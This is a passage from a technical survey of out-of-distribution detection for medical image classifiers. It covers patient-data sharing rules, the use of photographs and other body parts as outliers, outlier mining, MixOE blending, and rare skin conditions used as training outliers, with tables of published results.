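Pooling scans from many hospitals would help with rarity and with dependence on one site, and US law allows it under certain conditions. Guidance from HHS, the US health department, gives two ways to de-identify patient data under HIPAA, the federal privacy rule. An expert can determine and document that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Alternatively, the hospital can remove 18 types of identifier, provided it knows of no way to identify a patient from what remains. Either way, the privacy rule then no longer restricts use of the data. The HIPAA Journal's *What Is A Limited Data Set Under HIPAA?* explains that hospitals that meet certain conditions can also share a "limited data set", which is still identifiable, for research without asking each patient.

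HHS acknowledges that de-identification loses information and leaves a small risk that patients could be identified. Some of the lost information matters for outlier exposure. The 18 identifiers include device serial numbers, which could show whether the in-distribution images and the outliers came from the same machine. They also include full-face photographs, so images of skin diseases that affect the whole face are harder to share.

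International pooling is also subject to a US Justice Department rule that took effect on April 8, 2025. According to CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*, it places requirements on US people and organisations that give bulk personal data to recipients linked to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela or Cuba. The University of Pennsylvania's *DOJ Regulations Regarding Bulk U.S. Sensitive Data* lists a threshold of 10,000 people for health data, and the rule covers even de-identified data. A large X-ray collection shared with a hospital in Shanghai could easily reach that threshold.

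In the European Union, a law creating the European Health Data Space should eventually make pooling easier. It will require hospitals and most other holders of health data to make the data available for approved purposes, including training and testing AI systems. But the rules on reusing data don't apply until March 26, 2029, and those for genomic and clinical-trial data don't apply until March 26, 2031.

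Once the rules apply, a developer will need a permit, which can last up to ten years and be extended once by up to ten more. The data will stay in a secure computing environment, and users can download only non-personal data from it. The environment's operator must delete the health data within six months after the permit expires. Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason. A developer could train a network in this environment with outlier images from many hospitals, but other researchers couldn't download and reuse those images, as they did with 80 Million Tiny Images, unless the images counted as non-personal.

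The law is strictest for data on rare diseases, where outliers are scarcest. Even non-personal data can count as "highly sensitive" when sent outside the EU if patients might still be identified because they are few and live far apart, as is generally true of people with a rare disease.

### Why web photographs do not fill the gap

Suppose a developer trains a chest X-ray classifier with web photographs as outliers instead of scans. The network can minimise the outlier loss by detecting colour alone, and once it gives uniform probabilities to every colour photograph, it learns nothing more from them. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' formula, p(ID|x) is then close to one for every X-ray, including one that shows an unseen disease. The network's output is therefore the same as an ordinary classifier's and can be wrong with the same confidence.

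Converting the photographs to grey would remove the colour cue but leave differences in texture and framing, since nearly all the X-rays show a ribcage from the same angle. An X-ray with an unseen disease has almost none of these differences. A rib fracture, for example, may change only a small part of the image.

Good performance on unrelated images is therefore weak evidence that a detector will recognise unseen diseases. Narayanaswamy and colleagues tested G-ODIN, a detector that uses no outliers in training, on a classifier of colorectal tissue slides. Its AUROC was 91.8% against other kinds of medical image, such as skin and retina photographs, but only 53.8% against types of colorectal tissue that were absent from training. On blood cells, the figures were 88.7% and 53.9%. The gap was smaller on one set of abdominal CT images, at 95.8% and 89.9%, probably because the unseen classes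 there were different organs, which are easier to tell apart than types of tissue. A colour shortcut cannot explain these gaps, since G-ODIN never trained on photographs. But a developer who tested only with unrelated images would miss both these gaps and such a shortcut.

Medical images can also make poor outliers. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which is not about medicine, warns that when the outliers come from a different dataset, a detector tends to overfit the covariate shift between the two datasets. If the ID X-rays came from one hospital and the outliers with a new disease from another, the network could learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. Mubarka and colleagues report that their detector picked up differences between hospitals in tissue slides, which they count as a success. The same behaviour would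 be a drawback for a clinic that wanted to flag new diseases but accept familiar ones from a neighbouring hospital.

### Why results on photographs may not carry over

Without medical outliers, a developer might choose a detector by its performance on photographs. Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested whether detectors rank the same way on chest X-rays. They began with a standard test, in which a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 photographs has to flag images of house numbers. They then trained two classifiers on CheXpert, a large chest X-ray dataset. One separated an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung, with fractures as outliers. The other separated lung opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) from fluid around the lung, with fractures and pneumonia as outliers. They excluded X-rays that showed both a training condition and an outlier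 condition.

The table shows the AUROC of four of their detectors, including MSP. A deep ensemble applies MSP to the average class probabilities of several separately trained networks. The Mahalanobis detector fits a bell-shaped distribution to the network's features for each ID class and measures how far a new image lies from the nearest of these distributions. ODIN slightly changes every pixel to make the classifier more confident, on the assumption that this raises confidence more for ID images than for outliers.

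| Detector | CIFAR-10, house numbers as outliers (%) | Enlarged heart or collapsed lung, fractures as outliers (%) | Lung opacity or fluid, fractures and pneumonia as outliers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.9 | 67.8 | 45.8 |
| Deep ensemble | 96.0 | 70.4 | 44.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 98.4 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| ODIN | 96.4 | 84.1 | 86.2 |

The Mahalanobis detector was the best of the four on photographs and the worst on the first X-ray task. Berger and colleagues suspected that it had too many features to handle, about 401,000 per X-ray compared with 41,000 per photograph, but combining features to reduce their number made detection slightly worse. When they plotted the features, the fractures overlapped heavily with the two known conditions, so distance from those conditions was little help in detecting fractures. ODIN's pixel changes pulled the two known conditions further apart, which may explain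 its lead.

This comparison changes the difficulty of the task as well as the type of image. House numbers look very different from CIFAR-10 photographs, while a fracture is near-OOD for a chest X-ray classifier. The ranking might also have changed on a harder test with photographs. The X-ray classifiers were also less accurate at their normal task, at 89% and 76% compared with 95% for CIFAR-10.

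However, other medical studies support the same conclusion. Cao and colleagues' ranking of methods was almost the opposite of one from an earlier study of natural images, even though they used the same code for the methods that both studies tested. After an extensive search for the best settings, they concluded that the data and tasks caused the difference. Wollek and colleagues found that most benchmark results did not carry over to chest X-rays.

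The medical studies also disagree with each other. In Cao and colleagues' benchmark, ODIN was among the detectors that did no better than guessing on unseen chest diseases, yet it did well for Berger and colleagues. Berger and colleagues used an easier setting, with two known conditions instead of ten and no overlap between known and unseen ones, but neither study tested whether this explains the difference. Both studies ranked detectors, not outlier sets, but if the ranking of detectors can change this much, a developer shouldn't assume that the best outlier set for photographs will also be the best for scans.

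### Genomic sequences and patient records

Developers working with genomic data also have to build their own outlier sets, but they have better tools for it. In *Improving protein domain classification for third-generation sequencing reads using deep learning*, Du, Shang and Sun (2021) trained a network to assign stretches of DNA to 86 groups within one large protein family. Most human DNA belongs to none of these groups, so the network has to reject most of what it receives. For outlier exposure, they simulated the output of a sequencing machine from a reference copy of the human genome, then used a matching program to remove any stretch that resembled the target family. This left 800,000 outliers.

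Training with this set reduced the overlap between the confidence scores of ID sequences and outliers from 26.1% to 22.0%. The gain is modest, even though the evaluation outliers closely resembled the training outliers, since both were human DNA from outside the target family. Du and colleagues could draw on a nearly complete genome and check automatically for contamination, but radiologists have no equivalent catalogue of everything a chest X-ray can show and no program that can confirm a disease is absent.

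Real patients' DNA is harder to share than a reference genome. The US bulk-data rule's threshold for genomic data is only 100 people.

Clinical notes and other patient records come under the same privacy laws as scans. HHS warns that people who de-identify records may remove too much or too little if the records contain unexplained abbreviations known only to a few employees. Those abbreviations also make Wikipedia a doubtful source of outliers for clinical notes, since a network could probably tell the two apart by writing style alone.

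## Borrowing photographs and other medical images as outliers

The easiest substitute for a purpose-built outlier set is a dataset that someone else collected for another purpose. A developer of a chest X-ray classifier can download a large set of photographs, or thousands of X-rays of hands and elbows, and treat every image as an outlier. Training on these images works well for detecting inputs that show the wrong body part. It is much less clear whether it helps detect unseen diseases, and experiments on unseen bird species and car models suggest that it doesn't if the images are used as they are.

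### Other body parts and photographs as outliers for chest X-rays

Wollek and colleagues, who showed that CheXnet detects lung disease in an X-ray of a knee, also tried to fix the problem by using borrowed images as outliers. The uniform target of standard outlier exposure doesn't suit CheXnet's 14 independent probabilities, so they trained the network to give outliers a low probability for every condition. They also added a fifteenth output, "no finding", which should be high for a healthy chest X-ray and low for an outlier. Without this output, both would have the same target, a probability of zero for every condition.

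The detection rule, called in-distribution voting, gives each output its own threshold. An output above its threshold counts as a vote that the image is a chest X-ray, and one vote is enough for the system to accept the image. For example, a chest X-ray with a collapsed lung might score 0.8 for that condition and almost zero for everything else, and the system would accept it. The system flags an image only when none of the fifteen outputs exceeds its threshold. A hospital would set the thresholds using validation data that include both chest X-rays and outliers.

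The outliers came from four public collections. IRMA has X-rays of many body parts, and the researchers used its anatomical codes to remove the chest images, which left 7,720. MURA has X-rays of bones in the arm and hand, Bone Age has X-rays of children's hands, and ImageNet has web photographs. IRMA was the smallest collection and had 3,088 images available for training, so the researchers drew random samples of the same size from the others. This gave about one outlier for every 25 chest X-rays. A mixed set had 1,544 photographs and 1,544 IRMA images. The tests used 3,860 further images from each of the three X-ray collections.

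The table gives the AUROC of voting with three of these outlier sets, and of two detectors that use no outliers. One treats a high maximum logit as a sign that the image is in-distribution. The other, the Mahalanobis detector, measures distance in feature space.

| Detector and training outliers | IRMA (%) | MURA (%) | Bone Age (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest logit, no outliers | 67.5 | 71.6 | 78.6 |
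| Mahalanobis distance, no outliers | 97.3 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| Voting, 3,088 photographs | 93.8 | 89.8 | 90.3 |
| Voting, 3,088 IRMA X-rays | 99.8 | 99.6 | 100 |
| Voting, half photographs and half IRMA | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100 |

Photographs helped more than one might expect. A network can tell a photograph from an X-ray by colour alone, yet this one also became much better at rejecting hands and elbows. Perhaps it learned something about the layout of a chest, which photographs and hands both lack. But the photographs still did worse than the Mahalanobis detector on all three tests, by between 3.5 and 8.7 points. A developer with only a few thousand photographs would have done better here using that detector, which needs no outliers.

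X-rays of other body parts did better than either. Their scores in the IRMA column are somewhat inflated because the training and test outliers came from the same collection. The other two columns are a fairer test, although IRMA is so varied that it probably includes hands and arms. *Automated echocardiography view classification and quality assessment with recognition of unknown views* describes this problem in heart ultrasound. Its researchers added the available unknown views to training as a reject class, and noted that these had become "known unknowns" and no longer tested what the study had set out to detect.

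An X-ray does not necessarily make a good outlier. After training on all 8,179 available hand X-rays, the network reached 100% on other hands but only 71% on IRMA, far below the result with 3,088 photographs. A smaller sample of hands did better than the full set. A network trained on only one unfamiliar shape can reduce the training loss by learning to recognise that shape, and more pictures of it may only reinforce this. Varied outliers also worked better than narrow ones in the experiments on everyday photographs.

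Training on outliers can also make the network worse at diagnosis. Without outliers, its average AUC across the fifteen labels was 83.0%. With sets of 3,088 outliers, the average ranged from 82.4% to 83.3%, differences too small to support much of a conclusion. With 217,818 photographs, almost three for each chest X-ray, it fell to 80.2%. The AUC for hernia dropped from 91.3% to 82.1%, while the AUC for "no finding" fell by less than one point. But the larger set raised detection to between 97% and 100%, roughly what the Mahalanobis detector had achieved without it.

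The study's most important limit is that every test outlier showed another body part, so it didn't test unseen diseases. Its labels may even make them harder to detect. "No finding" means that none of the 14 conditions is present, so a chest X-ray with a broken rib and nothing else counts as "no finding" in training, and the network learns to treat it as in-distribution. The outlier sets don't correct this because none of them contains an abnormal chest.

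Researchers usually remove mislabelled and unusable images before training. Wollek and colleagues advise caution about this, because those images are real examples of what a deployed model will receive, and a few thousand of them could serve as outliers for both training and validation.

### Photographs as outliers for diseased leaves

Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, ran a similar test in plant pathology, a field that also has specialised images and small datasets. The classifier, trained on 8,527 images, sorts photographs of apple leaves into healthy leaves and four diseases: scab, rust, powdery mildew and frog-eye leaf spot. For outliers, Shah borrowed 1,600 photographs from ImageNet-O, a set of pictures chosen because ordinary classifiers confidently mislabel them. The test outliers were cars, close-ups of textures, and flowers, with flowers as the near-OOD case.

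The table gives AUROC for five of the methods. The second method replaces the softmax with five independent yes-or-no outputs and uses no outliers. Balanced accuracy is the average accuracy over the five leaf classes.

| Method | Borrowed photographs in training | Cars (%) | Textures (%) | Flowers (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | No | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 | 93.4 |
| Independent outputs | No | 75.1 | 84.4 | 79.4 | 94.2 |
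| Outlier exposure | Yes | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 | 93.6 |
| Energy margins | Yes | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 | 92.3 |
| Reject class | Yes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 94.4 |

All three methods that used the photographs beat both methods that didn't. On flowers, though, plain outlier exposure was only about three points ahead of the independent outputs, which need no extra data. Shah treats the reject class as an approximate upper bound and leaves it out of the ranking, arguing that it assumes labelled outliers from the start. That exclusion is hard to accept, since outlier exposure and energy margins used the same 1,600 photographs. The difference was in the training. The network with a reject class started again from ImageNet weights, while the other two methods fine-tuned a finished leaf classifier. The result suggests that the way a network learns from borrowed photographs can matter a lot on a small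 dataset, but it doesn't show why.

Small datasets also made training more likely to go wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that training with outliers from the beginning could work even better than fine-tuning, but Shah could not get outlier exposure to converge stably that way. During fine-tuning, a high learning rate combined with a heavy weight on the outlier loss made the network drift towards uniform predictions on leaf images as well as outliers.

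As with the chest X-rays, distance in feature space was a competitive method. Shah scored each image by its distance from its five nearest training images in the network's features. On flowers, this gave an AUROC of 81% with the original network, trained without outliers, close to the 82.6% from outlier exposure. After training with energy margins, the same distance score reached 98%, so the photographs had improved the features and not just the final score.

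Flowers are a weak substitute for the near-OOD inputs that matter most. A grower would want the system to flag a leaf disease it wasn't trained on, and Shah didn't test one. The original dataset had rarer classes that could have been used for this test, but the study kept only the five most common. The experiment also casts doubt on judging nearness by eye. Cars look much less like leaves than flowers do, yet most of the detectors performed about the same on cars and flowers.

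### Choosing the most informative images

If a large set of photographs harms diagnosis and a small one improves detection too little, a developer could try to choose the small set better. Some evidence suggests that outliers close to the ID data are more useful, since IRMA X-rays improved the chest network's detection more than the same number of photographs did. However, as *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* points out, researchers have no model-independent measure of closeness, and an image can resemble the ID data in appearance but not in meaning, or the reverse. Hand X-rays look more like chest X-rays than photographs do, yet they were less useful as outliers.

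Hard-outlier mining needs no general measure, because each round of training uses the outliers that are most difficult for the current network. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, did this with a reject class. Before each pass through the training data, they drew 400,000 random images from the auxiliary set and computed the network's reject-class probability for each. They sorted the images by this probability, lowest first, so that those most easily mistaken for ID data were at the top of the list. They then skipped a fraction q of the list and trained on the next 100,000 images. Setting q = 0.125, for example, skips the 50,000 hardest.

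The table shows the percentage of test outliers that the detector wrongly accepted when it accepted 95% of in-distribution images. The auxiliary set was 80 Million Tiny Images.

| ID data | q = 0 | q = 0.125 | q = 0.25 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.4 | 26.9 | 32.4 | 32.3 | 38.6 |

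The hardest outliers worked best for the house-number classifier but not for the CIFAR classifiers. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to near-duplicates of CIFAR images in the auxiliary set, which are the hardest for a network to reject because they are pictures of its own classes. When the researchers switched to a version of ImageNet with far fewer near-duplicates, q = 0 became the best setting for all three classifiers.

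This is a serious problem for hospitals. If a set of limb X-rays contained a few chest X-rays with the wrong code, random sampling would seldom pick them, but mining would pick them repeatedly. Choosing q isn't easy either. Chen and colleagues chose it on validation outliers, as a developer would have to, and settled on 0.5 for CIFAR-100, but 0.125 would have been better on the test outliers.

Mining still paid off. With the same training method but random outliers, the CIFAR-100 detector let through 51.5% of test outliers, against 32.3% with mining. (Both versions also trained on deliberately perturbed outliers, to protect the detector against attacks.)

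Ming, Fan and Li (2022), in *POEM*, object that always taking the images that seem hardest relies too much on the network's current estimate of the boundary. Their method scores an image by w·φ(x), where φ(x) is the network's feature vector and w is a set of weights. A large positive score means a clear outlier, a large negative score means clear ID data, and a score near zero means the image is close to the boundary. If three candidates score −0.2, 1.5 and 4.0, the first is the most informative because it is closest to the boundary. The method draws a new w before each pass from a probability distribution over possible weights, instead of using one fixed w. Different draws place the boundary slightly differently, so training explores images that a single estimate would overlook.

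With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and a shrunken version of ImageNet as the auxiliary set, POEM accepted 15.1% of outliers at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. Random sampling with the same energy loss accepted 19.3%, and the greedy method from *ATOM*, without its protection against attacks, accepted 20.0%. Tripling the number of random outliers lowered random sampling's rate only from 19.25% to 19.19%, while training time rose from 5 hours to 8.9. POEM took 10.3 hours to train.

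Mining is attractive for a chest X-ray classifier because it could search a large set of photographs without training on all of them. Wollek and colleagues chose their 3,088 photographs at random. Training on the 3,088 hardest of the 217,818 might improve detection without harming diagnostic accuracy, but they didn't make that comparison.

However, mining can only choose from images in the auxiliary set, and it may not help with near-OOD images. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023) tested CIFAR-10 classifiers on CIFAR-100 images, a standard near-OOD test, in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. At the usual threshold, plain outlier exposure wrongly accepted 29.4% of the CIFAR-100 images and POEM wrongly accepted 35.1%.

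### The gap between borrowed and real outliers

Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why a better selection may not be enough. They derive an upper bound on the error of a network trained with outlier exposure:

R(trained network) ≤ min [R_ID + λ R_aux] + λ L W(D_real, D_aux) + terms that shrink as 1/√n and 1/√m

The left side is the network's expected loss on ID data plus λ times its expected loss on the outliers it will receive in use. The first term on the right is the lowest loss that any version of the network could achieve on ID data and auxiliary outliers together. In the last part, n is the number of ID images and m is the number of auxiliary outliers.

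The middle term measures how much the auxiliary outliers differ from the real ones. W is the Wasserstein distance between their distributions. If each distribution were a heap of sand, W would be the smallest average distance the grains must travel to turn one heap into the other. L is the fastest rate at which the outlier loss can change as an input changes. If λ is 0.5, L is 0.1 and W is 8, the term is 0.4, whether the developer has a thousand photographs or a million.

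This fits the finding that tripling the number of random outliers made almost no difference. Liznerski and colleagues similarly found that the number of borrowed pictures had little effect on detecting damaged screws in factory photographs. But an upper bound only limits how bad the results can be, so distant outliers can still work well, as when landscapes helped a house-number classifier reject emojis.

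Wang and colleagues reduce the middle term by training against every distribution within a distance ρ of the auxiliary one. In the new bound, W becomes W − ρ, or zero if ρ is larger than W. With ρ = 3, the term in the example falls from 0.4 to 0.25. But the first term grows, because the network has to handle the worst outliers in the whole region.

The method takes the feature vector of a borrowed image and moves it, in ten small steps, in the direction that most increases the outlier loss, with a penalty for the distance travelled. The network is more confident about the altered vector than about the original, and is then trained to be uncertain about both.

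The table compares this method with plain outlier exposure and the two mining methods. It gives the percentage of outliers each method missed, averaged over five test sets. All four methods used 80 Million Tiny Images and the same type of network, so the figures differ from those in the earlier papers.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 4.7 | 43.1 |
| ATOM | 2.8 | 37.8 |
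| POEM | 2.8 | 34.8 |
| Distribution augmentation | 2.7 | 29.7 |

On the near-OOD test, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, it let through 25.5% of outliers, compared with 29.4% for plain outlier exposure. But AUROC rose only from 94.2% to 94.3%, so the overall ranking of images hardly changed.

This approach would be hard to apply to a chest X-ray classifier that uses photographs as outliers. Nobody can measure W without a sample of the real outliers, but it is presumably large for unseen diseases, so ρ would have to be large too. But chest X-rays showing an unseen disease are very similar to ordinary chest X-rays, so a region that stretched from photographs to the unseen disease would nearly reach the ID data, or include them. The network would then have to give both confident and uncertain predictions for almost the same images. Wang and colleagues saw a milder version of this conflict on CIFAR-100,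 where training could fail when both ρ and the step size were large.

### Blending borrowed images with in-distribution ones

Another way to bring borrowed images closer is to mix them with the ID data. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, developed this method, MixOE, for fine-grained tasks, in which the classes and the likely outliers all look alike. They tested it on four sets of photographs: aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds. In each set they kept 90 to 200 classes as ID data and held out 12 to 55 others, so a bird classifier had to reject species absent from its training data. This is closer to the problem of unseen diseases than any of the tests on hands, flowers or house numbers.

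The auxiliary set was WebVision, a collection of web photographs, with 491,000 pictures related to the four subjects removed. Plain outlier exposure with the remaining photographs worked very well when a bird classifier was given a photograph of a car, but was slightly worse than using no outliers when the classifier was given an unseen kind of bird. Selecting the hardest photographs as outliers reduced performance further on aircraft, cars and birds.

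To see why, Zhang and colleagues plotted the network's features in two dimensions. Pictures of other subjects fell in a compact region, and the borrowed photographs surrounded it. Unseen kinds of the same subject were scattered much more widely, and many lay near or inside the known classes, where there were no borrowed photographs.

MixOE fills some of that space with blends. It takes an ID image x_in with label y_in and an outlier x_out, and combines them with a random weight a between 0 and 1:

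x_mix = a × x_in + (1 − a) × x_out

y_mix = a × y_in + (1 − a) × U

Here y_in gives the correct class a probability of one, and U is the uniform distribution, as before. The label therefore approaches U at the same rate as the image approaches the outlier. The method is standard outlier exposure when a is 0 and ordinary classification when a is 1.

The three-class skin classifier from earlier could be trained on a picture of a mole blended with a photograph of a forest, with a = 0.6. A pixel with brightness 200 in the first picture and 50 in the second becomes 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 50 = 140. The target for "mole" is 0.6 + 0.4/3, or about 0.73, and the other two classes get 0.13 each. If the network gives the blend probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, its probability for "mole" is 0.17 too high, and training lowers that logit. For a pure outlier with the same output, the excess would be 0.57.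 The correction is smaller here because the blend still contains some of the mole picture.

A second version cuts a patch from one image and pastes it into the other instead of blending the two, and it usually did better. The table shows the percentage of outliers each method caught while accepting 95% of ID images, averaged over three random choices of held-out classes. In the table, MixOE refers to the cut-and-paste version.

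| ID data | Unseen kinds: MSP | Unseen kinds: outlier exposure | Unseen kinds: MixOE | Other subjects: MSP | Other subjects: outlier exposure | Other subjects: MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 21.4 | 20.1 | 29.5 | 71.2 | 98.8 | 99.3 |
| Cars | 56.1 | 52.5 | 68.9 | 87.4 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Butterflies | 32.8 | 31.0 | 40.2 | 88.5 | 93.4 | 93.9 |
| Birds | 22.4 | 21.4 | 26.7 | 68.7 | 98.0 | 91.9 |

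MixOE detected more unseen kinds on all four datasets, although plain outlier exposure was somewhat better at rejecting other subjects on the bird dataset. MixOE also raised classification accuracy by about one point on average, while plain outlier exposure lowered it slightly. Zhang and colleagues suspect that blends close to the ID images act as extra training data, which would help most when a class has only tens of images, as in many medical datasets.

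The photographs did help, since blending ID images only with each other gave smaller gains on unseen kinds and rarely improved detection of other subjects. Adding this ID-only blending to standard outlier exposure as a separate loss cut accuracy by up to 10%. The two losses can set different targets for images that the network can barely distinguish. MixOE avoids this conflict by tying the label to the proportions of the blend.

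Medical images would strain that link between label and proportions. A bird usually fills much of its photograph, so a patch that covers 30% of the picture leaves most of the bird visible. A lung nodule may take up a tiny part of an X-ray. A patch of the same size could hide the nodule completely, and the label would still give it a weight of 0.7. The fading version keeps the nodule in place but makes it fainter, and faint nodules are exactly what a radiologist wants the system to find. A developer might need to keep patches away from marked lesions, which requires marks that many datasets lack. (Some methods cut and blend patches from ordinary scans alone, with different labels and a different aim.)

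Blending also has a limit that no choice of patch or weight can remove, because a blend contains only what was in its two sources. An X-ray of a healthy chest mixed with a photograph of a forest shows ribs, a heart and some leaves at various strengths, but never the pattern of a disease absent from both. The network learns from such blends to lose confidence as familiar anatomy disappears. In a patient with an unseen disease, however, most of that anatomy is still there, with something small added.

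Unseen birds are an easier case in this respect, because a new species largely recombines beaks, wings and colours that the network has already learned. Even so, MixOE missed 73% of them. Borrowed medical images might supply some of the missing patterns. MURA includes abnormal bones, so blending a broken arm into a chest X-ray would at least give the network an example of a fracture. If a disease doesn't resemble anything in the borrowed collections, a developer needs real cases of disease or a way to imitate them.

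## Using rare diseases and a handful of real outlier cases

Hospital archives contain real cases of rare diseases. There may be only five or ten patients with each disease, too few to train a classifier to diagnose it, but together the rare diseases can account for a large share of patients. In one collection of skin photographs from US clinics, the 26 most common conditions made up about 80% of cases, and hundreds of rarer ones made up the rest. A developer can pool the rare cases as training outliers, in the hope that the network will also flag rare diseases it has never seen.

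These cases avoid the main weakness of borrowed images. They come from the same clinics and cameras as the ID images and show the same parts of the body, so a network can't easily reject them by colour, framing or hospital. The network has to learn something about the diseases themselves to tell these cases from ID images.

### A skin classifier and 199 rare conditions

Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested this idea on 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. Medical assistants took up to six photographs per case with ordinary digital cameras, and several dermatologists supplied the diagnosis. The researchers removed cases with more than one condition so that no outlier photograph was also labelled with a common disease, which made the data tidier than what a clinic sees.

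The 26 conditions with at least 100 cases each became the ID classes. The other 199, some with only a single case, became outliers. Roy and colleagues divided the outliers by condition, so that no rare condition appeared in more than one of the three sets. They also kept each patient in a single set.

| Set | Common cases | Rare conditions | Rare cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 8,854 | 68 | 1,111 |
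| Validation | 1,251 | 66 | 1,082 |
| Test | 1,192 | 65 | 937 |

The test therefore measures whether a network that has seen 68 rare conditions can recognise 65 different ones. Roy and colleagues point out that the result may underestimate performance in a clinic, where some patients would have one of the 68 conditions from training.

### One output for each rare disease

A single reject class would have to cover 68 conditions that may look nothing like each other. Roy and colleagues instead gave each rare condition its own output, so the network had 94 outputs in all, and trained it with what they call the hierarchical outlier detection (HOD) loss:

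loss = −ln p(c|x) + λ × [ −ln p(g|x) ]

Here c is the correct condition for case x, and g is its group, either "common" or "rare". The probability p(g|x) is the sum of the probabilities of the conditions in that group. The first term rewards the exact diagnosis, and the second rewards putting the case in the right group. At test time, the OOD score is the sum of the 68 rare-condition probabilities.

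Suppose the three-class skin classifier from earlier has three extra outputs for rare conditions A, B and C. On a training photograph of A, it gives mole 0.40, melanoma 0.05, keratosis 0.05, A 0.30, B 0.15 and C 0.05. The first term is −ln 0.30, or 1.20. The probabilities of the three rare conditions add up to 0.50, so the second term is −ln 0.50, or 0.69. With λ = 0.1, the total loss is 1.27.

If the network moves 0.30 of its probability from "mole" to B, the probability of A doesn't change, so the first term is still 1.20. The probabilities of the rare conditions now add up to 0.80, so the second term falls to 0.22 and the total loss falls to 1.23. The network is therefore penalised less for mistaking one rare condition for another than for mistaking it for a common one.

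Adding up the probabilities of the rare conditions matters for a disease with no output of its own. A photograph of a fourth rare condition might get probabilities of 0.30 for mole, 0.05 for melanoma, 0.05 for keratosis, and 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15 for rare conditions A, B and C. "Mole" is the most probable single condition, but the three rare conditions add up to 0.60, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the photograph.

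The second term works a little like label smoothing, a training technique that gives the wrong classes a small share of the target probability. In the original example, the first term pushes the logit for B down with a gradient of 0.15, because B is the wrong answer. The second term pushes it up by the same amount before weighting, because B belongs to the right group. With λ = 0.1, the net gradient is 0.135, so training still lowers the logit for B, but slightly less than it would with the first term alone.

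A large λ is harmful because the second term does not penalise mistakes within a group. For a photograph of a mole, the term is equally low whether the network predicts "mole" or "melanoma".

### How well the rare cases worked

The table shows AUROC on the 65 unseen conditions and diagnostic accuracy on the common ones. Each row except the ensemble averages five networks that started from the same weights, pretrained on a very large collection of ordinary photographs.

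| Method | Rare cases in training | AUROC (%) | Accuracy on common conditions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 68.1 | 69.1 |
| MSP | No | 72.1 | 69.1 |
| Standard outlier exposure | Yes | 72.9 | 68.2 |
| One reject class | Yes | 75.6 | 72.8 |
| 68 rare outputs, λ = 0 | Yes | 78.3 | 75.6 |
| HOD loss, λ = 0.1 | Yes | 79.4 | 74.0 |
| HOD loss, λ = 1 | Yes | 71.3 | 50.5 |
| Diverse ensemble | Yes | 83.0 | 76.3 |

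Standard outlier exposure gained less than one point, even though it used the same 1,111 rare cases. This may be because the classifier misdiagnosed almost a third of the common cases, so it was probably unsure about many of them, and the MSP score can't separate ambiguous ID images from outliers.

Most of the remaining gain came from the labels of the rare conditions. Splitting the reject class into 68 outputs raised AUROC by 2.7 points. Adding the group term raised it by another 1.1, which is about the size of the variation between training runs, but lowered FPR95 more clearly, from 72.9% to 65.9%. A hospital that files its unusual cases under "other" would have to label them by condition before using separate outputs.

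The rare cases also made the network better at diagnosing common conditions, but this benefit depended on its pretraining. With three other kinds of pretraining, the HOD loss still beat a single reject class by about two points of AUROC, but accuracy on common conditions was between 2.3 and 5.3 points lower. Roy and colleagues had kept the version of each network with the best AUROC on the validation outliers, and they suggest that accuracy peaked at a different stage of training.

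The researchers trained 40 networks with different pretraining and loss functions, then built the diverse ensemble one network at a time, adding whichever most improved detection on the validation set. The final five all used the HOD loss. Three had learned from ordinary photographs before the skin task, and the other two had also learned from unlabelled skin photographs. An ensemble of five HOD networks with identical pretraining reached 81.6%, so more than half of the diverse ensemble's gain over a single network came from averaging, and the rest came from mixing the two kinds of pretraining.

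An AUROC of 83.0% still leaves many errors. The ensemble's FPR95 was 61.4%. Depending on which group counts as positive, a clinic would either flag 61% of its common cases or miss 61% of its rare ones. Neither would be practical unless a dermatologist reviewed many cases.

Dermatologists sorted the unseen conditions by the worst harm they could cause if left untreated, and detection was best for the high-risk group. AUROC was 89.2% for high-risk conditions, 81.4% for medium-risk and 83.3% for low-risk. An ensemble of five networks with a single reject class, pretrained on ImageNet, scored 81.6%, 77.9% and 75.1% for the same groups. The high-risk result is encouraging but is based on only 64 cases. AUROC for dark brown and black skin rose from 77.3% to 94.3%, but this result is much less certain because the test included only 18 rare cases and 28 common ones.

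Roy and colleagues also estimated the clinical harm of errors. They assigned a penalty of 1 to any wrong diagnosis, including a common diagnosis for a rare condition, and 0.5 to withholding a diagnosis from a patient with a common condition. The diverse ensemble had a lower penalty than the simpler ensemble at every threshold they compared, and its penalty was lowest when it flagged 92% of the rare cases. That threshold would probably be too strict for a clinic. Rare conditions made up 44% of the test cases, compared with about 20% of the original collection, so withholding diagnoses from patients with common conditions would add more to the penalty in practice than it did in the test.

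### More conditions or more cases

To find out how many rare conditions are needed, Roy and colleagues trained the HOD network on parts of the outlier set.

| Rare conditions in training | Rare cases in training | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (MSP) | 0 | 72.1 |
| 17 | 230 | 73.1 |
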